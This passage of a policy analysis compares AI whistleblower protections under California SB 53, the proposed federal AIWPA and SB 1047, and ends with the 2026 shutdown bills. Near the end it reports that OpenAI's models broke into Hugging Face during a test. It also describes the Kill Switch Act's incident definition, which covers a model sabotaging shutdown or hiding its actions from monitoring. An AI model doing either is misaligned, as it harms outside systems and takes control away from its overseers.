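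The engineer could also sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, the common-law claim Luskin recommends. As a covered employee, she can cite SB 53's clause as the policy her dismissal violated. She could recover compensation for lost earnings and distress, as well as punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit. California's general rules would probably give an employee three years to sue under the statute and two years to bring the public-policy claim.

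Employees can take many retaliation complaints to California's Labor Commissioner instead of going to court, normally within one year. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists the laws the commissioner enforces. The June 2026 version includes section 1102.5 but not SB 53's retaliation clause. The omission may be an oversight, because SB 53 mentions an "administrative proceeding brought pursuant to this section".

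She could instead try section 98.6 of the Labor Code. The department describes it as protecting employees who exercise "any rights afforded them under the Labor Code", which arguably include the right to make a protected report. It presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activities, and the engineer lost her job after about 42. The employer can also owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000.

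Section 1102.5 also has a $10,000 penalty, which the Institute for Law & AI treats as the penalty for retaliation under SB 53. But FindLaw's text of the section limits the penalty to "each violation of this section". The engineer reported a danger that broke no law, so the company violated section 1107.1 but perhaps not section 1102.5. Unless section 98.6 applies, she may not be entitled even to the $10,000. If she had also reported that the company broke its own safety framework, she could claim the penalty under section 1102.5.

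The figure is small and dates from 2003, when California legislators added it in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, according to a California Supreme Court opinion. Inflation has since cut its value by more than 40 per cent.

### The route through the AIWPA

As introduced in May 2025, the AIWPA would send the engineer to the Labor Department. The U.S. Congress text adopts the procedure of section 42121(b) of title 49, from a law that protects aviation workers who report safety problems, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the part of the department that investigates whistleblower complaints. Her claim would take this course:

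1. She files a complaint with the department. The aviation law allows 90 days, as OSHA (2003) explains in its rules for handling such complaints.
2. OSHA investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order the company to reinstate her before a full hearing, and the company's objections do not suspend that order.
3. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

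The bill also adopts the aviation law's burdens of proof, which match SB 53's.

An employee could lose her claim by relying on the wrong deadline. For a federal lawsuit, the AIWPA sets limits of six years from the violation and three years from when she knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill appears to adopt the 90-day limit for that step. If she spent four months looking for a new job before she called a lawyer, she could be too late. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives employees 180 days to complain. Congress could fix this problem by writing a longer deadline into the AIWPA.

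Under the AIWPA, an employee who wins before the department or in court must receive reinstatement with the seniority she would have had, "2 times the amount of back pay otherwise owed" with interest, and compensatory damages. Those damages include her legal costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorney's fees. The department or the court can add "any other appropriate remedy". Sarbanes-Oxley, on which much of the AIWPA seems to be based, requires back pay only once. The AIWPA does not expressly provide for punitive damages or a penalty payable to the government.

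### Remedies in SB 1047, New York and Illinois

SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53 but given them much less help in court. In the bill's final text, the only remedy its whistleblower clause gave an employee directly was a temporary or preliminary court order. The clause set no special burden of proof and gave her no right to legal fees. The Attorney General could have sued for a penalty of up to $10,000, but only for retaliation "that would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". The bill's new protection was for employees who reported dangers that broke no law, and retaliation against them would often not have met that condition.

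It is also unclear who would have received the money. Section 1102.5 awards the penalty to the employee, but SB 1047 directed penalties collected by the Attorney General to a state law enforcement fund. The Attorney General could have sought "monetary damages" too, but the bill did not specify whether the employee would receive any.

In Illinois, an engineer in the same position would sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act because SB 315 creates no private right of action, as the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 notes. Amendments that took effect in January 2025 expanded the remedies available under the Whistleblower Act.

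| Text | How the employee enforces it | Compensation | Penalty for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (August 2024, vetoed) | Request for a temporary or preliminary court order | None listed for the employee | Up to $10,000 in some cases, through the Attorney General |
| SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | Lawsuit, with temporary orders | Legal fees; damages probable but not listed | Up to $10,000 if another Labor Code section also applies |
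| AIWPA, as introduced (May 2025) | Labor Department complaint, then federal court | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees | None |
| New York section 740 (current wording, in force since 2022) | Lawsuit within two years | Reinstatement, lost wages, legal costs; punitive damages for wilful or malicious conduct | Up to $10,000 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended from 2025 | Lawsuit | Reinstatement, back pay, up to $10,000 in extra damages, legal fees | $10,000, payable to the employee |

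### What the engineer's claim is worth

If the engineer is out of work for 18 months, she loses $600,000 in salary. Double back pay under the AIWPA would be $1.2 million. The California penalty, if it applied, would add at most $10,000, or about nine days of her pay.

Courts normally subtract what an employee earned elsewhere. The table compares the first case with one in which, after six months, she finds a job paying $250,000 a year. It leaves out interest, legal fees and damages for distress.

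| | No work for 18 months | New job after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Salary she would have earned | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Earnings from the new job | $0 | $250,000 |
| Back pay | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| Back pay under the AIWPA | $1.2 million | $700,000 |
| California penalty | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

Salary may be the smaller part of her loss, because AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. Suppose shares worth $1 million would have vested during those 18 months. The AIWPA does not settle whether a court should count them as back pay, which the bill doubles, or as compensatory damages, which it does not. She would receive $2 million for the shares if they were back pay and $1 million if they were compensatory damages.

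Under SB 53, lost share value does not count when deciding whether a danger reaches the $1 billion threshold. This exclusion does not limit what a dismissed employee can recover. The San Francisco Public Press misread it, reporting that SB 53 prevents a whistleblower from suing over a fall in the company's share price.

Eighteen months may also be optimistic. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its Ethical AI team after she protested a colleague's dismissal, has said she was terrified she would never work in technology again, according to the same newspaper. It also cites a Washington Post report that whistleblowers at Meta faced years of unemployment. Back pay covers only past losses, so an employee whom no other developer will hire also needs compensation for lost future earnings. The AIWPA's provision for "any other appropriate remedy" could include such compensation.

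### Deterrence and SB 53's $1 million penalty

SB 53's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, does not apply to retaliation. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four grounds for the penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The employee receives none of the money.

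Retaliation could still lead to the larger penalty indirectly. If a large developer's published framework promised not to punish employees who raised safety concerns, dismissing the engineer might breach the framework, and the Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of the framework.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that a $10,000 fine will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but that an employee's own lawsuit might. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The engineer's $1.2 million under the AIWPA is 120 times the fine, and the same company takes in that much in less than a day.

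Compensation alone is therefore unlikely to worry the largest developers much. But in a lawsuit, the employee's lawyers can demand internal messages about the model and question executives under oath, and a jury trial takes place in public. A company that wanted to hide a test result might fear this exposure more than the damages. Under SB 53, it could often avoid a public trial by enforcing an arbitration agreement, which the AIWPA would not allow.

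### Evidence from other industries

Strong legal remedies have not always helped employees. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) studied the Labor Department's decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, more than 700 in all. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the initial investigation stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals heard by administrative judges. The act used the same employee-friendly burden of proof that SB 53 and the AIWPA adopt.

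Moberly found that officials read the act's legal requirements strictly and sometimes misapplied them. A favourable burden of proof does little for an employee who loses because the statute does not cover her or her report. The same problem could arise under SB 53, because a developer can dispute who is a covered employee and what counts as a catastrophic risk. The AIWPA's broader definitions give a developer less to dispute.

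These rates are an uncertain guide to how AI employees would fare. They come from the law's early years, before Congress strengthened it in 2010, and they don't count settlements as wins, even though employees with strong claims may be the most likely to settle. AI engineers can also afford better lawyers than most workers, and under SB 53 they go directly to court.

Research on whether whistleblower laws increase reporting has focused on financial rewards. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The paper attributes much of the difference to the False Claims Act, which gives whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers from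 fraud. Healthcare employees can often claim a share because their companies receive a lot of government money.

The same study found that 82 per cent of the named employees had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure may overstate the risk to a typical whistleblower, because it covers only frauds that became public and employees whose names were known.

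*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compared companies newly subject to whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank with companies already subject to similar rewards under state laws. It estimated that the federal programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. But Dodd-Frank combined rewards with stronger protection from retaliation, so the result does not show the effect of protection alone.

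Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA offers a reward. Copying Dodd-Frank's scheme into SB 53 would achieve little at present. The scheme pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties, but only when they exceed $1 million, and a single penalty under SB 53 cannot exceed that amount. Even without that minimum, the employee would receive at most $300,000 from one such penalty, less than the engineer's annual salary.

Money may matter less to people who report a danger to life. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical misconduct and different combinations of rewards, duties and protections. Rewards had less influence when participants thought the misconduct was very serious, and a small reward could discourage reporting. These findings seem to fit a researcher who fears a mass poisoning better than the healthcare results do, although survey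 answers do not reliably predict what people would do with their own jobs at stake.

The research on fraud has another limit when applied to AI. Researchers can count frauds before and after a new law because investigators can eventually establish whether a company falsified its accounts. But a catastrophe that an AI employee warns about may never happen, either because the employee was wrong or because the company listened. Researchers would instead have to study how many warnings employees gave, how companies responded, and what happened to those employees.

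### SB 53's first year

By early December 2026, there were no publicly known lawsuits under SB 53's whistleblower clause and no public accounts of a covered employee using it to report a developer. This is weak evidence about how often employees have needed or used the law, because SB 53 exempts their reports from public records requests, companies often require confidentiality in settlements, and arbitration is private. An employee dismissed in January 2026 would also probably have three years to sue, until January 2029.

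The clause also covered few employers at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, and so the only company clearly required to have an anonymous internal channel. According to an article that Mondaq republished that month, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official incident reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime.

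Some company policies predate SB 53. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. That same month, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised employees protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Neither document shows whether employees trust the channels or what happens to those who use them. No developer appears to have published figures on reports made through an SB 53 channel.

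The San Francisco Public Press investigation, the most detailed journalism on the clause, dates from December 2025, just before the law took effect, so it assessed the wording and the negotiations behind it, not the law's results. When its reporter asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law covered concerns raised before harm occurred, he answered "before or after", and the law's text supports that answer. He also said he had no plans to update SB 53.

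The first official figures should come from the Attorney General, who must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports "beginning January 1, 2027". The summary will cover only reports the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will omit those that employees made only to their companies or to federal authorities. SB 53 does not require it to include how many reporting employees later lost their jobs.

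## Why this clause spread more easily than liability or shutdown rules

Two rules in SB 1047 drew much more criticism than its whistleblower clause. One required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the other let the state sue a developer that caused harm by breaking the bill's safety rules. States have passed three frontier AI laws since the veto. None contains either rule, but two contain a whistleblower clause.

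The most likely reason is that, after the veto, legislators preferred rules that give the government information over rules about how safe a model must be. Other states then copied the law that California did pass. Transparency and incident-reporting rules also fit this explanation, and they spread further than the whistleblower clause.

### SB 1047's shutdown requirement

The final text from the California Legislature would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. If a university had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer would not have needed a way to stop that copy. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut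 off customers who used the clusters to train or run models.

The developer would have decided when to shut a model down. It would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol and, when shutting a model down, consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not let any official order a shutdown directly, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules.

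### SB 1047's liability provisions

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue developers only for violating the bill, not for all the harm their models caused. The most important duties were to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or enabling critical harm, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. If a gang had used a model to attack a city's water system, the state would have had to prove that the developer broke one of these duties, for instance by leaving out an appropriate safeguard.

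If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would have faced up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, for which the bill set no maximum.

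Courts would have judged "reasonable care" partly by comparing the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that built similarly powerful models. They would also have considered whether the developer followed its protocol and how rigorously it investigated risks. The bill did not let victims sue under these provisions, but it left other laws in place, so they could still have brought ordinary negligence or product liability claims.

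### What later bills kept

The table covers the main general bills on frontier AI since the veto. "Liability" here means a penalty or lawsuit for causing harm or releasing an unsafe model, not a fine for failing to publish a document or report an incident.

| Text | Transparency | Incident reporting | Whistleblower clause | Liability | Shutdown requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
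| RAISE Act, as introduced (March 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, as enacted (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, but officials could suspend a model |

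The RAISE Act is marked "partly" because its sponsors' original version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The next table counts the RAISE Act once and separates proposals from laws.

| Rule | Proposals that included it in at least one version | State laws that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Incident reporting | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
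| Whistleblower clause | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Liability | 1 of 5, in part | 0 of 3 |
| Shutdown requirement | None known | 0 of 3 |

These figures exclude single-subject bills, such as the AIWPA and the 2026 shutdown bills, and less prominent state bills. The Massachusetts bill modelled on SB 1047 may have kept more of the original, so a complete count could show that shutdown and liability rules spread further, though the number of enacted laws would stay the same.

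Legislators also made fewer separate decisions than the count suggests. Wiener left shutdown and liability rules out of SB 53 in early 2025. Illinois legislators and the New Yorkers who rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026 worked from SB 53, so they started without those rules. Only Bores, who wrote the first RAISE draft, is known to have worked from SB 1047 itself. He kept the whistleblower clause and some of the liability rules but not the shutdown requirement.

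Two independent decisions are too few to test statistically why one rule spread and another did not. The better evidence is what supporters and opponents said about each rule and when they said it.

### The cost of compliance

A whistleblower clause costs developers little to follow. They have to post a notice, run a reporting channel and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and several large developers already had such channels. The usual California penalty for retaliation is $10,000, whereas the developer in the $100 million example could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation under SB 1047.

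The work of complying explains only part of the pattern. Transparency rules require more work than a whistleblower clause, yet all three state laws include them. A shutdown requirement may also take little work if a model runs only on computers that the developer controls.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar risk assessment procedures. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, said the requirements were "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". But much of its letter concerned penalties and legal uncertainty, which a developer could fear even if the requirements were technically easy to meet.

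### Models in existing law

Legislators could assemble a whistleblower clause largely from existing statutes. SB 1047 used the Labor Code's rules on temporary court orders, Wiener took SB 53's burden of proof from the same code, and the AIWPA's sponsors borrowed an enforcement procedure from aviation law. Employers and courts already knew how most of these rules worked.

Wiener had no comparable legal model for the shutdown requirement, and legislators changed its definition twice between early June and late August 2024. Having a familiar legal model therefore helps explain why the whistleblower clause did better.

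Courts have applied the reasonable care standard for well over a century, so a liability rule had at least as much existing law to draw on as the whistleblower clause. Precedent therefore does not explain why the clause did better. Existing law may also have reduced the demand for a new liability rule, because people harmed by a model can already sue in state court. But in California, employees who wanted to report a danger that broke no law had no comparable legal remedy.

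### Rules that do not define a safe model

A liability rule needs some test of how safe a model should be. SB 1047's tests were "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", and neither the companies nor the state could predict how a court would apply them to such a new technology. SB 53 avoids having to define how safe a model should be because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

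The whistleblower clause also avoids the question of whether a model is safe enough to sell. The Attorney General can receive an employee's warning without first answering it, and a court in a retaliation case has to decide instead whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

Anthropic's preference for SB 53's disclosure rules over SB 1047's technical mandates fits this explanation. So do Hochul's negotiated changes to New York's bill, which removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but kept the disclosure duties.

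Newsom's veto message only partly supports the explanation. He objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, which sounds like a complaint about rules for models. But in the passages the committee reproduced, he does not specifically criticise the shutdown requirement or the liability provisions. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", so he may have wanted a better liability rule rather than none.

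The explanation is also weaker for the shutdown requirement than for liability. A developer can have an off switch without anyone agreeing on what makes a model safe, and SB 1047 let the developer choose the conditions for using it.

### Open-weight models and small developers

Some companies release a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and they cannot recall the copies afterward. If a law required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, the developer could comply only by never releasing the weights.

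SB 1047's critics read the shutdown requirement that way. The Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers "must build 'full shutdown' capabilities into their models", which would impede open releases. In the bill's text at the time, the requirement covered all copies on computers in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a cluster operator. The Chamber called its exception for some licensed models unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

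Legislators addressed the problem in two steps:

- The committee's amendments in June limited the rule on modified versions to those "controlled by a developer". According to the committee, developers could also build the shutdown ability into the hardware that ran a model, not the model itself.
- The final text added the same limit to the original model, which the June wording had left without one.

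In June, the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", and by late August the shutdown requirement was no longer impossible to meet. But opponents had spent months calling the rule a threat to open models, and the bill failed even with the final wording. When Wiener tried again in 2025, he had little reason to reopen the dispute.

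SB 53 came close to including a shutdown rule in July 2025, when amendments would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control. The committee's September summary of what a framework must contain omits that disclosure, so California ended up with neither a shutdown requirement nor the weaker disclosure rule.

The argument about small developers was less convincing, because SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to modify, which few start-ups could afford. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies by giving special treatment to their models and anything built on them. This objection was more about competition than the cost of an off switch.

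### Uncertainty about liability

Open models created a further problem for liability because other people could change them after release. Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions until someone else had done a large amount of extra training. The June version set that amount at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 required for the bill to cover a model.

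The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under those conditions. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It estimated that about 200,000 tokens of extra training, roughly one part in 65 million, can begin to change a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore alter a model with very little training, and the original developer might still have to defend itself in court.

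The final bill reduced this risk by requiring reasonable care instead of the June version's "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. It also dropped a requirement that executives certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which had raised the possibility of criminal liability. Still, a developer could not calculate its maximum exposure, because the bill put no limit on damages.

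A company can estimate its potential losses much more closely under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A retaliation lawsuit is also easier to price than a claim over a mass poisoning, since the loss is mainly one person's pay and shares. This difference in exposure probably explains more of the industry's resistance than the cost of day-to-day compliance.

SB 1047's harsher liability and shutdown rules seem to have drawn opponents' attention away from its whistleblower clause. The passages the committee quoted from the 2024 letters by the Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress do not mention the clause. In September 2025, when SB 53 had no liability or shutdown rules, the Chamber of Commerce and two allies gave the whistleblower clause its own section in their letter. Wiener removed contractors from the clause the same month.

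### Scandal and bipartisan support

OpenAI's exit agreements became public while SB 1047 was still in the legislature, and the scandal seems to have affected the bill's wording. The committee opened its June analysis with a passage from the Right to Warn letter and reported that Wiener had promised to expand the whistleblower protections. According to the committee's summary, the clause at that point covered reports that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. By August, it also covered reports of dangers that broke no law, the gap the letter had described.

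The timing does not prove that the letter caused the change, but it fits closely. The scandal explains later events less well. Two years after it, Illinois legislators passed a clause copied from SB 53, and New York legislators dropped theirs while the scandal was still well known.

Bipartisan support helped the clause spread, though the liability and shutdown rules had some too. The California Senate first passed SB 1047, including its shutdown and liability rules, 32–1, nearly as lopsided as the 37–0 vote for SB 53 a year later. In Congress, Republicans and Democrats have co-sponsored bills on all three subjects.

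The whistleblower clause had broader organised support. Whistleblower charities, employment lawyers and unions have defended whistleblower laws in other industries for decades, and many of them backed the AIWPA. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists four groups that support the 2026 AI Kill Switch Act, all focused on AI policy: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Legislators can also oppose companies silencing their staff without believing that AI could kill thousands of people.

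### Research on how policies spread

*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (2011), by Todd Makse and Craig Volden, compares expert ratings of 27 criminal justice policies with how those policies spread among states between 1973 and 2002. Experts rated each policy on its advantage over existing law, its compatibility with current practice, its complexity, how easily others could observe its effects, and how easily a state could try it out. States were generally quicker to adopt policies that had clear advantages and fitted current practice, and slower to adopt complex ones.

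The whistleblower clause extends a familiar kind of employment law, so it fits with existing rules and is relatively easy to understand. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was unfamiliar, and its liability rules depended on difficult judgements about risk and about who controlled a modified model.

The clause has low observability. Reports to the California Attorney General are confidential, and the state had published no figures when the Illinois General Assembly approved SB 315 in May 2026. When Illinois legislators copied the clause, they could see that Newsom had signed it and that Anthropic had supported it, but not whether it protected anyone.

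Makse and Volden's findings are only a rough guide here. They studied crime policies that had decades to spread among 50 states, whereas frontier AI laws have reached three states in under two years. With so few states, one governor's preference can outweigh all of a policy's attributes, as Hochul's may have done in New York.

### Whether the clause spread on its own

The clause may have spread mainly because of the bills that contained it. Both state laws with a whistleblower clause are packages built around transparency. Bills that dealt only with whistleblowers did worse. Colorado's HB25-1212 did not become law, and Congress has not passed the AIWPA. The House version of the AIWPA had not reached a committee drafting session by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

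Other proposals in Congress also put whistleblower protection in a larger package. The American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026, combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for AI whistleblowers. It had not reached a drafting session either. The House passed a narrower measure in July 2026, when it approved its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212. Lau and colleagues report that one provision would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections. Few members are likely to have voted for or against a trillion-dollar bill because of that provision.

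However, the California Senate approved SB 53 before Wiener added its transparency rules, so the whistleblower clause could win a vote in one chamber without them. The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have transparency rules but no whistleblower clause.

Being bundled with other provisions probably helped the clause become law, but legislators still had to choose to include it. They included it more often than liability or shutdown rules, but less often than incident reporting. They sometimes had to narrow the clause to keep it. California's clause survived partly because it no longer covered the contractors whom SB 1047 would have protected, so counting clauses makes the spread look larger than counting protected workers would.

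### Liability bills since 2025

California has still passed legislation on AI liability. Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed AB 316, a law by Assembly member Maggy Krell. It bars a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that its system did not cause the harm.

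AB 316 succeeded where SB 1047's liability rules failed, perhaps because it creates no new duty or penalty and leaves courts to apply ordinary law. It also covers AI of any size, so it avoids Newsom's complaint about rules that focus on the largest models.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. The RISE Act, which Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works. There is no sign that either bill had passed by December 2026.

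A third proposal may go further. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising an AI bill from 2023, and drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, as relayed by WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A duty to mitigate harm could range from a reporting rule to a right to sue. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz said the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill.

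### The shutdown bills of 2026

The shutdown requirement returned after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. Lieu said AI companies had no legal obligation to keep a way to shut down their own systems, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), which cites the BBC. SB 1047 would have created that obligation in California.

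The new bill goes further than SB 1047 because it lets the government order a shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes how it would work:

1. A covered company must be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down.
2. If an incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order a response in proportion to the danger, after consulting other officials.
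3. The company, not the government, carries out the order. It must also preserve the model's weights and records.
4. Officials can check that the company complied, including by inspecting its premises.

An incident could be a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring systems. It could also be unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, thresholds well below those SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

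Lieu and Moran avoided much of the 2024 dispute over open models and small companies. Their bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only to companies that run such a system for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company would apparently not have to control copies that other people had downloaded.

But the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Congress could fix this by covering internal tests that affect outside systems.

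The bill's critics focus on the government's role. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials probably could not use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warned that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. A whistleblower clause raises none of these questions, because it gives officials a warning and leaves their powers unchanged.

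Thierer's point about speed is a good argument against relying on federal orders in an emergency, but a weaker one against requiring companies to have an off switch, which they could use without waiting for an order.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill closer to SB 1047 in the US Senate. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews, Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

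Paul objected to the number of systems the bill would cover, a problem that Lieu and Moran had tried to solve with their cost and revenue thresholds. His objection, like the failure of the AIWPA under the same procedure later that month, is weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted. On 29 September, Cruz blocked an AI safety bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The procedure stopped whistleblower, shutdown and general safety bills.

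The whistleblower clause's advantage over shutdown rules is much clearer in the states than in Congress. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend models but no whistleblower clause. Shutdown rules also have an influential supporter in Lieu, whom House Democrats elected in November to chair their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends in January, but in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.
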